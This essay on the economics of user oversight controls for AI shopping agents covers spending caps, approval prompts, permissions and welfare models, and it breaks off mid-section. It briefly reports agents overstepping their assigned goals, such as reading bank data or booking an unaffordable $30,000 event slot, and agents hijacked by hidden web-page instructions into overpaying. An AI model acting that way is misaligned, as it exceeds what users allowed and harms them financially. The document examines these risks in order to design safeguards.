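# Whether markets will supply user oversight functions in AI agents to a socially optimal degree

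## User oversight functions and the question about their supply

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes actions for a user, such as browsing, booking or paying, with few step-by-step instructions. A user oversight function, or control, is a feature that lets the user see, limit, approve, stop or undo what the agent does. Examples include a spending cap and a button that cancels an order. The developer, the company that builds an agent and offers it to the public, decides which controls to include. Some controls make people more willing to use the agent, and some reduce what the developer earns from it. It is an open question in the economics and governance of AI whether competition between developers will produce enough controls, given the interests of everyone agents affect.

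Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, set agents apart from two older kinds of software. A chatbot exchanges messages with its user, while an agent acts on the outside world, for instance on a flight-booking site. A conventional program such as a sorting routine runs a fixed procedure, while an agent can work from an instruction that leaves a good deal out. Much of the need for oversight comes from those omissions. CBS News described one case in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*: Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it secured a slot for $30,000, which he could not afford. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect instructions to become more general still, along the lines of "go make $1 million", and they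 consider it unclear how reliably users will be able to control what an agent does with them. (Hadfield is an author of both papers.)

### One purchase, from instruction to payment

When Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT in June 2026, its chief product officer, Jack Forestell, gave the example of a customer who asks for wireless headphones under $150 and leaves the chatbot to find and buy a pair (*Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Controls can act on such a task before it starts, while it runs and after it ends. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, found that they already oversee agents at all three stages by setting constraints in advance, following the agent as it works and reviewing the result.

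Permissions determine which data and tools an agent can reach, such as the user's email, saved addresses or payment card. A typical permission has three settings: allow, block, or ask each time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, argues that a developer cannot set permissions once for all its users. Its example is a rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct a traveller who books through a specialist service, and it would still allow the agent to share the details of a traveller who never wants them shared.

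Permissions can also apply to kinds of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day. The agent's consequential actions fell into four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Seven of the day's 18 actions went beyond the assigned goals. In one, the agent read the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. An agent might overreach in the same way in the headphone task, since bank records would help it guess what the buyer can afford. A block on private data would prevent this.

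The user can exclude merchants or restrict the agent to a named list, and can limit spending. In the Agentic Payment Protocol (AP2), a technical specification for purchases by agents, the *Payment Mandate* that authorises a payment can list permitted merchants and set a range for the amount, a budget across repeated payments, and a window of dates. A budget limits total spending on repeat orders, which a cap on each payment does not. With a cap of $150 per payment, an agent that reorders every month can spend $1,800 in a year, but a budget of $500 would stop it after three $150 orders.

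Who enforces the limits matters as much as what the limits are. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant checks the order, and the company that supplies the card credentials checks the payment, as does the card network where one takes part. These checks must run in deterministic code with no AI model involved, so an agent that has misread its instructions, or that an attacker has hijacked through text on a web page, still cannot exceed the cap. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, an earlier shopping feature in ChatGPT, similarly used payment tokens that worked only for specific amounts and merchants.

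A payment limit does not control the choices an agent makes within it. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a vacation for under $3,000, where the agent can choose a nonrefundable ticket, pay extra for insurance, or split the cost over several charges without asking the traveller again. The agent can also follow paid suggestions within the limit. Suppose six pairs of headphones cost less than $150 and one seller has paid to have its pair come up first. A filter on paid suggestions would drop that pair, label it, or rank all six without regard to payment. AP2's payment limits would not catch the sponsored pair, because at $149 from a permitted merchant it satisfies all of them. The filter also needs information that a spending cap does not. A card network can read the price and the merchant from the transaction, but usually only the parties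 to the advertising deal know that the seller paid for its ranking. A bank or card network could therefore supply a spending cap if the developer did not, but it could hardly supply an ad filter.

At checkout, the user gets an approval prompt, which is a request for consent before the agent takes a particular action. Under AP2, the user can either review and approve the finished order or approve a set of limits beforehand and let the agent sign for any order that fits them. In both cases, the consent screen must run without an AI model because AP2's designers treat the agent itself as a potential attacker. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, began with approval of each purchase and left spending limits for later, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

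Three controls remain once the headphones are on their way.

- An activity log records what the agent did. A good one separates the decisions that the shopper approved from those that the agent made alone, a record which, as PYMNTS notes, often does not exist.
- Undo reverses an action, through a cancellation, a refund or a card dispute. American Express promised in April 2026 to protect eligible customers from charges that an agent's error caused, CBS News reported. Some actions have no reverse, and Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist easy reversal because it makes demand hard to predict.
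- Revocation ends the agent's access. Walmart, for one, planned to let customers delete an agent's profile from their accounts at any time, according to tv3.lt's *Pirks už jus, bet su jūsų nustatyta riba*, a Lithuanian news report. Research has paid revocation little attention: Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

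### Monitor, interface, and who intervenes

Chan and colleagues use the term oversight layer for a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention, together with an interface through which someone can intervene. That person might reject an action or give the agent more information. In the headphone task, the monitor might flag a seller with no trading history, and the interface would let the buyer refuse the order or tell the agent that any seller is acceptable if the card covers returns. Many controls consist mostly of one part. A spending cap is nearly all monitor because it only compares two numbers, while a prompt before every purchase has a monitor that flags everything, so it is nearly all interface.

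The user need not be the one who intervenes. A manager could review the agents that employees use, and a trusted automated system could stand in when the monitor flags too many actions for a human to read. Michael and Roesner found that AI reviewers already approve actions in some commercial agents, and that users had little ability to see or control these reviewers. Payment companies also do some of the oversight. Axios reported in *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) that under Visa's arrangement with OpenAI, users would decide how much the agent may spend, where it may shop and which purchases need their approval, while Visa would watch for fraud and handle refunds and disputed charges.

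Retailers and banks also limit what agents can do, sometimes against the user's wishes. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, and JPMorgan Chase restricts outside agents on customer accounts, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?*. These blocks may prevent some of the same losses as a user's own controls, but they are not user oversight functions because they give the user no say.

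Chan and colleagues list four benefits of an oversight layer, some of which extend beyond the user. The layer can stop an unsafe action, such as a payment to a thief who has hijacked the agent. It can call in a human when the agent is stuck, which avoids a restart. It can record that a user explicitly approved an action that went on to harm another party, which makes responsibility easier to assign. It can also show which agents' actions overseers reject most often, which would help insurers set terms. The user gets most of the value of the first two, but much of the value of the records goes to injured parties and insurers, who are not the developer's customers.

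### The passage that raised the question

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* catalogues nine kinds of technical system that could surround agents, from identity checks to ways of reversing their actions, and considers who would have reason to adopt each. In one short paragraph on the adoption of oversight layers, Chan and colleagues argue that developers could have strong incentives to build them because oversight makes agents more usable. But they write that "it is unclear if the market will provide them to a socially optimal degree", and that it is also unclear what that degree would be. Roughly, it is the amount of control beyond which adding more would harm society more than it helps.

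The authors question whether markets will supply enough user oversight functions because companies may hold back features that users would like if those features reduce revenue. They think social media companies have done this with finer controls over feeds, and suspect that AI companies could likewise hesitate to let users limit an agent's profitable activities, such as making financial transactions and viewing advertisements. They also raise a separate difficulty that would remain even if no control reduced the developer's income. People ignore warnings that are too frequent or hard to follow, and AI monitors that catch more problems cost more to run. The authors call for further study of whether the default market outcome would be good, and ask what governments could do if it is not.

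The paragraph contains an analogy but no data, which is unsurprising because OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, only in January 2025 and there was little to observe. It still implies a prediction that can be checked against later products. If usability drives the supply of oversight functions and revenue restrains it, controls that merely reassure users should be common, while controls over purchases and advertising should be scarce.

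### Where the developer's money comes from

The strength of that restraint depends on how a developer makes money. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note that human agents often take a percentage of the transaction. They doubt that AI agents will be able to charge comparable prices, because software costs almost nothing to copy. If extra computing power also brings diminishing gains in quality, they expect developers to give agents away and earn money from advertising, as search and social media companies do, or to bundle them with goods such as phones and services such as delivery. The alternative is to charge for subscriptions or paid tiers. The table lists the main sources of income and the controls that would reduce each.

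| Source of income | What brings in the money | Controls that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | A regular fee from the user | None directly |
| Commission | A merchant's payment for each sale through the agent | Spending limits, excluded merchants, approval prompts, undo |
| Advertising | Payment for a place among the agent's suggestions | Filter on paid suggestions |
| Data | What the agent's use reveals about the user | Permissions that block private data, revocation |
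| Own goods | Sales from the developer's own shop or services | Excluded merchants, a filter that also covers the developer's own products |

A developer funded by subscriptions earns the same whether the agent buys the $150 headphones or nothing, so a spending cap costs it no sales. But it pays to run the monitor, and a flat fee may not cover that expense.

Approval prompts and spending caps can raise or lower a developer's commission income. Instant Checkout charged merchants 4% of each transaction before OpenAI retired it in March 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. At that rate, the $150 headphones would bring in $6. If an approval prompt led one buyer in ten to cancel, the developer would lose an average of 60 cents per attempted order. If a buyer set a $100 cap and bought a pair at that price instead, the developer would lose $2. But these controls could also bring in commissions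 from buyers who would never let an agent use their card without a prompt or a cap. An ad filter may also attract some users, but the offset is weaker because each user who switches it on reduces advertising income.

A platform's interests in customer data and in selling its own goods matter most where a shopping platform runs the agent itself. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a platform that admits outside agents gives up insight into how customers shop and profitable chances to steer them toward options that earn it more. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents while promoting its own, tv3.lt reported, so users there lack control over which agent shops for them.

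There are four competing views on whether markets will supply enough user oversight controls. The first is that they will, because people will not trust an agent with their money if they cannot check or stop it. The second is that developers will withhold controls that reduce their revenue, and that users will struggle to notice this or punish them for it. The third is that even controls that suit users perfectly will do too little about harm to other people unless liability or certification rules make up the difference. *Delegation Rights* (2026) derives this result for the case in which users, rather than platforms, decide whether an agent may operate their accounts. The fourth is that more controls can leave users worse off, because people who face frequent prompts start to approve them without reading.

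## What a socially optimal level of user control would mean

Judging whether markets will supply enough user control requires a measure of "enough", which Chan and colleagues left open. By the usual standard in economics, the socially optimal level is the point beyond which a little more control would cost everyone together more than it saves them. "Everyone" includes the user, the developer, merchants, banks and people who had no part in the purchase. The user's best level counts only the user's own costs and savings, including the time that control takes. The two levels differ when an agent's mistakes also hurt other people.

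### What a control saves and what it costs

A control saves money when it stops a bad purchase, such as an order from a seller who never ships. It also saves users work by giving them the confidence to delegate. For example, someone who can cap an agent's spending may let it place the weekly grocery order.

The losses that user controls prevent have to be weighed against the controls' drawbacks. An approval prompt takes attention, and a purchase that waits for an answer can miss a sale price. Users sometimes refuse purchases that would have suited them because the prompt confused them or came at a bad moment. The developer also has to build and maintain the control. The best level usually lies somewhere between no controls, which would prevent none of the losses, and a check on every purchase, which would take users' time and attention even when there is almost no risk.

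The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, its guidance on appraising public spending, sorts the costs of a risk into categories that fit agents well. If an agent pays a fake seller $150 for headphones, the $150 is an impact cost, and the hour the buyer spends with the bank is a correction cost. The prompt that would have stopped the payment is a prevention cost. *The Green Book* tells officials to weigh prevention costs against the other two when deciding how far to reduce a risk.

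The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), faced this kind of choice with contactless cards. A PIN is much like an approval prompt, because it stops a thief with a stolen card but slows down every honest purchase. The FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025) put contactless fraud at £41.5 million in 2023, out of £708.7 million of unauthorised payment fraud. At that time, shoppers needed a PIN for any payment above £100. Requiring a PIN for every payment would have prevented much of the fraud. Instead, since March 2026 the FCA has let banks with strong fraud controls set their own limits, accepting some extra fraud in return for quicker payments and more flexibility. A commentator quoted in TechRound's *FCA set to increase £100 contactless payment limit in March 2026* cited FCA estimates that the change could add up to £31.3 million a year in fraud.

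*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) also supports a middle level of user control. In its main experiment, 48 people monitored AI agents and repaired their mistakes. In one condition, they checked the work only at the end. In the other, the agent paused at intermediate points, which the researchers chose to minimise the expected time for the whole task. The intermediate checks cut task time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. In an earlier round with eight participants, one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job by hand. The main experiment measured time, so it doesn't show how many purchases a person should check when a mistake costs money.

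Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight AI models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The researchers then capped them at one, two or three questions. Averaged over the three caps, the task score fell from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100, while a measure of the user's effort fell from 29.5 to 13.7. The questions that the caps removed had added little to the score relative to the effort they required. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the time humans have for checking as the scarce resource in an economy full of agents.

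### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a year for its user, who reviews q of them before the agent pays. The user reviews the riskiest purchases first, so each review is worth less than the one before. The q-th review saves the user 2 − 0.02q dollars on average, after allowing for good purchases cancelled by mistake, so the first review saves $1.98 and the hundredth saves nothing. Each review takes attention worth 50 cents to the user and saves other people 20 cents, for instance by sparing a bank the work of handling a disputed charge.

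The user gains from another review as long as it saves more than the 50 cents it costs. The user's best level is therefore where

2 − 0.02q = 0.50, which gives q = 75.

For society, the 20 cents also count, so the socially optimal level is where

2 − 0.02q + 0.20 = 0.50, which gives q = 85.

The ten reviews between 75 and 85 cost the user $1 more than they save the user, but they save other people $2. A self-interested user will skip them, although doing them would leave everyone together $1 better off.

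The same method gives the loss from any other level. The q-th review adds 1.70 − 0.02q dollars to the combined gain, an amount that falls steadily to zero at q = 85. If we treat q as continuous, the gains missed by stopping early form a triangle with base 85 − q and height 0.02(85 − q). Its area is the yearly loss:

½ × (85 − q) × 0.02(85 − q) = 0.01(q − 85)².

The formula also holds above 85, where the triangle measures attention spent on reviews that are not worth it.

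| Reviews per year | Net gain to the user | Gain to others | Combined gain | Loss compared with 85 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $72.25 |
| 15 | $20.25 | $3 | $23.25 | $49 |
| 45 | $47.25 | $9 | $56.25 | $16 |
| 75 | $56.25 | $15 | $71.25 | $1 |
| 85 | $55.25 | $17 | $72.25 | $0 |
| 100 | $50 | $20 | $70 | $2.25 |

The loss grows with the square of the distance from 85 reviews, so small errors matter much less than large ones. A market that gave users the 75 reviews that suit them best would fall short of the social optimum by only $1 per user per year. But if each review saved other people 40 cents instead of 20, the socially optimal level would be 95, and the loss at 75 reviews would be $4. A developer may prefer a different number from either of these, since reviews can affect its revenue.

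The table makes the loss from reviewing every purchase look small, partly because only 15 purchases lie beyond the optimum. It also assumes that the user reads the hundredth prompt as carefully as the first. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for how to build software around agents, warns that very frequent requests can make reviews worse, which would increase the loss from reviewing all 100 purchases.

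Other models also arrive at a middle level, by a different route. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a company's purchasing agent that reads a seller's web page containing hidden instructions to treat a rival as unavailable. The agent then orders forty times at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. In their model every action carries the same risk, but errors spread when nobody has checked the earlier actions. If a share a of actions goes unreviewed, the cost per action is

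c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa),

where c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread. When h is less than c, the cost is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh), or at a = 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. With β at 1.5 and harm at roughly a third of the review cost, people should review about a fifth of actions. With harm at 0.8 of the review cost, they should review more than nine-tenths, and if harm exceeds the review cost they should review everything.

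When a person reviews an agent's work matters as well as how often. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models a person who can review only some stages of a long task and picks the stages that minimise the sum of the remaining errors and the burden of reviewing.

None of these models gives a figure a regulator could use. Darapaneni and colleagues write that nobody has estimated their model's parameters, and that harm per unreviewed action should be measured first. They also point out that some actions benefit outsiders, so a full account would subtract those benefits from the harm.

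### Why a lost commission is not a social cost

The example omits the developer's commission because it is a transfer from the merchant, and losing it is not in itself a social cost. The UK government's guidance treats taxes, subsidies and fines the same way, since the payer's cost equals the recipient's gain.

Suppose the $150 headphones with a 4% commission cost $110 to make and ship. If the buyer would have valued them at $170, cancelling the order destroys $60 of value. If they are the wrong kind and worth only $90 to the buyer, cancelling saves $20. In both cases the merchant keeps the $6 commission that the developer would have received, and this transfer doesn't change either total.

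Transfers can still have real effects. Commissions help pay for building agents, so if a control cut them so far that a developer withdrew a useful agent, the loss would be a social cost. Transfers also affect who is better off, which is why the guidance requires officials to show them when analysing how a policy affects different groups. A rule that required a filter on paid suggestions would move money between private companies. Such rules are uncommon in the United States. *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* (Lienke, 2023) reports that in 2018 executive agencies issued 25 major rules that moved money to or from the government budget, and only one that involved other transfers.

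The same reasoning applies to some of the user's savings. If a review stops the agent from paying $149 for headphones on sale elsewhere for $100, the user saves $49 and the merchant loses $49. The example assumes that all of the user's savings come from avoiding real losses, such as purchases of goods that nobody wants. If half of the savings came from avoiding overcharges instead, the socially optimal level would fall to 70, below the user's best level of 75. A regulator that counts every dollar users save as a gain to society will therefore ask for too much control, and a developer that counts every lost commission as a loss to society will argue for too little.

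### What the example leaves out

Users differ in how much their time is worth. Suppose a review takes attention worth 20 cents for half of them and 80 cents for the other half, so that the socially optimal levels are 100 and 70. A single setting of 85 would lose $2.25 per person per year. If users chose for themselves, they would pick 90 and 60, and the loss would be $1 each. When users differ this much, an adjustable control does better than the best uniform rule, even though users ignore the harm to others. The FCA similarly noted that some customers might benefit from lower contactless card limits and others from higher ones. Zhang and colleagues report effort and task success separately because users differ in how much success they would give up to avoid a question.

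People also regret purchases that went exactly as they asked. Someone who orders a $400 jacket late at night may no longer want it in the morning. If we count regret as a loss, and a review prevents 10 cents of it on average, the user's best level rises to 80 and the socially optimal level to 90. But people also regret things they buy without an agent. Rothschild argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that researchers too often compare agents with an ideal rather than with what people achieve on their own. Regret that the buyer would have felt anyway should not count against the agent, though a review might still prevent it.

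Some people value making the decision itself, apart from any money it saves. If that is worth 30 cents per review to a user, the attention cost is in effect 20 cents, and the best levels become 90 for the user and 100 for society. Autonomy can also be a reason for less review, since a person who has decided to delegate the groceries may resent being asked about milk. Both kinds of user benefit from being able to choose, and from having a stop button even if they never press it. This strengthens the case for having a control but does not change how often people should use it.

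A harder problem is that users differ in their ability to review purchases. Suppose a review costs one user $1.50 of attention because the prompts are in a second language. That user's best level is 25 reviews a year, which takes the same $37.50 worth of attention as in the base example but yields a net gain of $6.25 instead of $56.25. Their 75 unreviewed purchases keep most of the risk. A calculation that only adds up costs and benefits would recommend fewer reviews for the person who is most exposed. Anyone who gives weight to the worst-off would look for clearer prompts, or for protection that takes no attention, such as automatic refunds. Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the FCA's guidance on contactless limits similarly stresses the effect of limit changes on vulnerable customers.

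Some harms have no obvious price, such as when an agent reveals a medical condition through a purchase or many agents share a bias toward one marketplace. Hadfield and Koh explain that such a shared bias could make prices stop reflecting what people want, which would affect even shoppers who do not use agents. This effect disappears if each shopper is too small to move prices and the agents' mistakes are random and independent. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which agents' mistakes lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.

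When the size of a harm is unknown, a regulator can ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. The UK government's guidance calls this figure a switching value. In the example, reviewing all 100 purchases becomes optimal if each review saves other people 50 cents instead of 20. A regulator that cannot put an exact price on leaked data may still be able to judge whether the harm exceeds that threshold.

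### Whose judgment of welfare counts

The example assumes we know what a review is worth to the user. There are three ways to decide this, and they can give very different answers. Suppose a user has not heard that attackers can hijack agents, and underestimates what each review saves by 50 cents. This user chooses 50 reviews but would choose 75 with full information. Suppose also that reviewing purchases keeps people in practice at managing money, a benefit worth 10 cents per review that they would ignore even if they knew about it.

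| Standard | User's best level | Socially optimal level |
|---|---|---|
| What the user chooses | 50 | 60 |
| What the user would choose if informed | 75 | 85 |
| What is good for the user | 80 | 90 |

The choice of standard moves the answer by as much as 30 reviews, while the harm to other people moves it by only 10.

Judging the level of control by what users choose is attractive because choices are visible and nobody has to claim to know better than the user. But this standard treats ignorance as a preference. If users ask for few controls because they do not know the risks, a market that supplies few controls counts as giving them what they want, and the question of whether revenue-minded developers supply too few hardly arises. The standard also gives inconsistent results when people keep default settings. The same person would "prefer" 15 reviews in one app and 75 in another.

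A standard based on informed choice removes both problems, but nobody can observe what a person would have chosen, so applying it requires guesswork. Rothschild adds that people's sense of their preferences is often imprecise, hidden or still changing, so for some purchases there may be no settled answer. Researchers can reduce the guesswork by letting people try several levels of control, showing them what each one caught and missed, and asking them to choose.

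A standard based on what is good for people can account for regret, lost skills and the position of the worst-off, but someone must decide what counts as good. An official who values financial skill could justify prompts that informed users would reject. Darapaneni and colleagues represent the wider version of this choice with the formula W = αE + βR + γC, where E is economic efficiency, R is the welfare of the least advantaged, C is what people are able to do, and the Greek letters are weights. They observe that most evaluations implicitly put all the weight on efficiency, and they want a legislature, court or expert body to set the weights openly. Better data would not remove the need for that decision. *Efficiency vs Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes four simplified funding problems in which it is far from obvious what a government should do, even with the best available figures.

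The base figures of 75 and 85 use the informed standard, which best suits a question about markets because it can capture shortfalls that users have not noticed without requiring anyone to overrule users who understand the risks. Readers who put more weight on autonomy or protecting vulnerable people will want to adjust the figures, and the calculations above show roughly by how much.

### Whether a control exists, how it is set, and how well it works

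So far the level of control has meant the number of reviews that actually happen. Developers affect that number indirectly, by choosing which controls to build, what the default settings are and how good each control is. A shortfall can come from any of these choices.

A control is worth building if its total benefit covers the cost of making and running it. At 85 reviews, the combined gain in the example is $72.25 per user per year, so a control that costs $5 million a year would pay for itself with about 70,000 users. The cost of building it affects whether the control should exist but not the best number of reviews, because that cost is the same however often people use it. Monitoring costs that rise with each review would lower the socially optimal number, from 85 to 80 if they were 10 cents per review.

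Suppose the developer lets users choose any number of reviews but sets the default at 15. If 80% of users never change the setting and the others move to 75, the average loss is $39.40 a year. With a default of 75, it would be $1. A list of features would be the same in both cases. Card payments show how strongly a default can influence outcomes. The FCA found that most UK payment firms kept their contactless limits at the regulatory maximum, although they could set lower ones, and only some let customers choose their own. Even after the rules loosened, it expected most firms to keep their existing limits for the foreseeable future, according to the FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*.

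The quality of the control can matter more than either. Suppose a badly designed prompt hides the seller's name, so that each review catches only half as many losses. The socially optimal level falls from 85 reviews to 60, because weaker reviews are less often worth the user's attention. The yearly gain falls by about three-quarters, from $72.25 to $18, and requiring users to make more reviews would not restore it.

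Zhang and colleagues measured this difference for agents' questions. Their measure of effort gives a higher score to a question that is hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself. Asking a customer to confirm the only order on their account scores higher than proposing a replacement that only the customer can approve, even though each is a single question. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with the measure in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference. Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each planned question against a record of the user's earlier answers, which lowered effort by another 13% under the same cap with little loss in task success. The two most efficient models, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6, gained more than twice as much task success per unit of effort as any other model in the test.

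## The case that markets will supply the controls

On the optimistic view, competition for customers will lead developers to supply controls. Someone who cannot check or stop an agent will not trust it with a payment card, so a developer that wants purchases to pass through its agent has to offer controls. If it leaves them out, a rival can add them and take its customers.

### How a control can pay for itself

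Shahidi and colleagues describe demand for agents as derived demand, meaning that people use an agent only for the result. Users weigh the quality of its decision against the effort it saves them, and may accept a slightly worse choice if it takes far less work. As with a human agent, they will want it to be capable, know their preferences and act on them faithfully.

Controls matter because a mistake can cost more than the saved effort is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent saves a shopper $10 worth of effort in buying headphones, but the shopper fears a 5% chance that it will lose $300 to a scam. The expected loss is $15, so the shopper doesn't use the agent. A $150 spending cap halves the expected loss to $7.50, so using the agent now leaves the shopper $2.50 better off on average. At a 4% commission, the developer earns up to $6 instead of nothing.

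Controls can also help developers keep existing customers. Suppose a customer places 20 orders of $150 a year, earning the developer $120 in commissions. If an approval prompt leads the customer to cancel one order in ten, the developer loses $12 a year. If 60% of customers leave after a mistake they notice, each such mistake costs the developer an average of $72 in a year's commissions. The prompt then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a noticed mistake by more than 12/72, or about 17 percentage points. If only 20% of customers would leave, it has to lower that chance by more than 50 points. Such commissions may become common. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that eight in ten merchants expect to pay them on agent sales.

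The argument therefore depends on how many users a developer would gain by offering controls and how many it would lose without them. Most of the evidence on both comes from surveys.

### What shoppers tell pollsters

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) coordinates the work on digital markets of four regulators, which cover competition, finance, data protection and communications. In June 2026, the DRCF's *Call for Input* (2026) invited views on which AI risks consumers would accept in return for the benefits. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the DRCF's later report cites figures that bear on the trust argument: 66% of consumers trust AI to compare prices, 11% trust it to place an order, and 60% would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake.

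When YouGov asked Britons about specific uses of AI in retail, 66% trusted it to compare prices across stores and 11% trusted it to place orders on their behalf, the least trusted use on the list. The article gives no sample size, but its figures for other industries match those in YouGov's companion article, so the data probably come from the same online polls of 1,287 UK adults on 4 December 2025 and 1,187 on 8 December. In the companion article, 72% said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without their approval for each action. Among Americans, YouGov found that 65% trusted AI to compare prices and 14% trusted it to place orders.

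The 60% comes from ACI Worldwide's *Six in Ten UK Consumers Would Stop Using an AI Shopping Agent* (2026). ACI, which sells payment software, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,080 UK adults online between 19 and 22 June 2026. Six in ten said they would stop using an AI agent "after just one mistake". That could mean anything from socks in the wrong colour to an emptied bank account, and people would probably react to these very differently.

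Adriana Iordan, an ACI executive, concluded that the industry should put control ahead of capability, with explicit approvals and hard spending limits. ACI stands to gain from that advice, and some of its own survey results suggest that controls will reassure only part of the public. Seven in ten respondents did not trust AI even when it followed rules they had set, and 44% would not trust a shopping agent however much it saved them. Only 43% trusted AI to keep to a spending limit. Some of the others could be reassured by a limit that a bank or card network enforces, whatever the agent does.

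Other surveys measure more directly whether people would leave. Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* reports that nearly nine in ten respondents in the United States, Australia and New Zealand wanted to see how agents make decisions, and about half said they would stop using agents if they lost that control. Visa has a commercial interest in this result because it sells payment controls. The FCA, which doesn't sell them, found in its consumer research that people are less willing to use AI for financial tasks as the AI gets more autonomy.

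Estimates of how many people would let an agent buy for them vary widely. PYMNTS found that only 6% would let one make a purchase on its own. In a Gartner survey of 322 US consumers, willingness to let AI make purchase decisions peaked at 11%, for cheap categories such as household supplies (IT-Online, *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions*, 2026). Russell's *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption* reports that 39% of Americans trust agents to make everyday purchases. The Independent's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them* gives a still higher figure, from a survey for the payments company Adyen. In Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest*, 58% were open to placing orders through an AI assistant, and 53% would require approval before any purchase.

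Much of this variation may come from the approval step. The lowest figures come from questions about an agent that decides or buys alone, and the highest from questions that leave room for the shopper to confirm. If so, the surveys support the optimists, because an approval prompt would turn many refusals into sales. However, the surveys used different samples, and none asked the same question with and without one.

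People's behavior casts some doubt on the survey evidence. Use of AI chatbots among UK adults rose from 31% to 54% in a year, according to the communications regulator Ofcom, although mistakes are common. Gartner found that 62% of US shoppers who had used AI for a recent purchase had received information that wasted their time. People evidently put up with errors when little is at stake, so the share who would really leave after one mistake is probably well below 60%.

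Experience has not made people more willing to delegate either. In PYMNTS's *The Money Prompt*, which draws on 31,447 US survey responses, interest in letting AI manage money directly fell from 20% in autumn 2025 to 16% in July to September 2026. It fell even though four in ten of those who used AI for money management said it had fully or mostly replaced their earlier approach. Developers therefore have a reason to offer more control, but the decline also suggests that the controls available so far have persuaded few people to delegate.

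### The industry's case against mandates

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body with many members that build AI agents, made the market argument to the DRCF. The regulators had asked whether simple settings, such as "never make purchases without confirmation", would help build trust. CCIA agreed in its *Response to Call for Input* (July 2026) that they would, and added that control is part of how agents compete for users, so regulators should be "cautious in assuming a market failure".

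CCIA's argument does not require users to understand the risks. Google and OpenAI have brands to protect, and a scandal would drive away even customers who had never looked at their settings. App stores and phone operating system makers also compete to offer a safe place to use AI. They can protect people who would never adjust a setting, and a control in the operating system could cover every agent on the phone.

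A second CCIA reply in August, also titled *Response to Call for Input* (2026), describes the risks of mandates. Its main example is cookie banners, which it says impose a large compliance burden and achieve little. It argues that repeated requests for consent would tire users and remove much of the reason for having an agent. Human supervision may suit a medical diagnosis but would be excessive for entertainment recommendations. CCIA would prefer a principle of legal continuity, under which whatever is illegal without an agent is illegal with one, and would let providers offer different levels of restriction to people with different risk tolerances.

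The argument about cookie banners is persuasive because a badly drafted rule would apply to every agent, whereas users can abandon a single badly designed product. CCIA's claim that competition already supplies these controls is weaker. Its members would pay for any mandate, and it cites no case of an agent that gained users by offering better controls. CCIA also warns regulators not to read too much into surveys, because people who favour human involvement in theory may react differently when it makes a service slower or more expensive. That warning applies equally to surveys in which people demand control, which are the main evidence for the trust argument.

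The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also thinks sweeping regulatory changes could be "heavy-handed" for now, according to *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, a summary by the law firm Bristows. Because the regulator is relying on existing consumer law, its position does not imply that competition is enough.

Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, offer some support for market discipline without arguing against mandates. They note that an agent run by a shopping platform may attract fewer users if people suspect it of serving the platform's interests. They also expect agents that ignore advertising to push some platforms toward subscriptions. But they are unsure how demand for faithful agents will translate into willingness to pay, and they consider the overall effect on welfare an open empirical question.

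### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple gave users control over ad tracking though no law required it. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that apps could once read by default. If a shoe shop's app and Facebook both read the same code, an advertiser could tell that both apps had the same user. In April 2021, Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which makes an app ask before it tracks someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone gives the app a row of zeros instead of the code. Users could already turn the identifier off in settings, so the main change was to the default.

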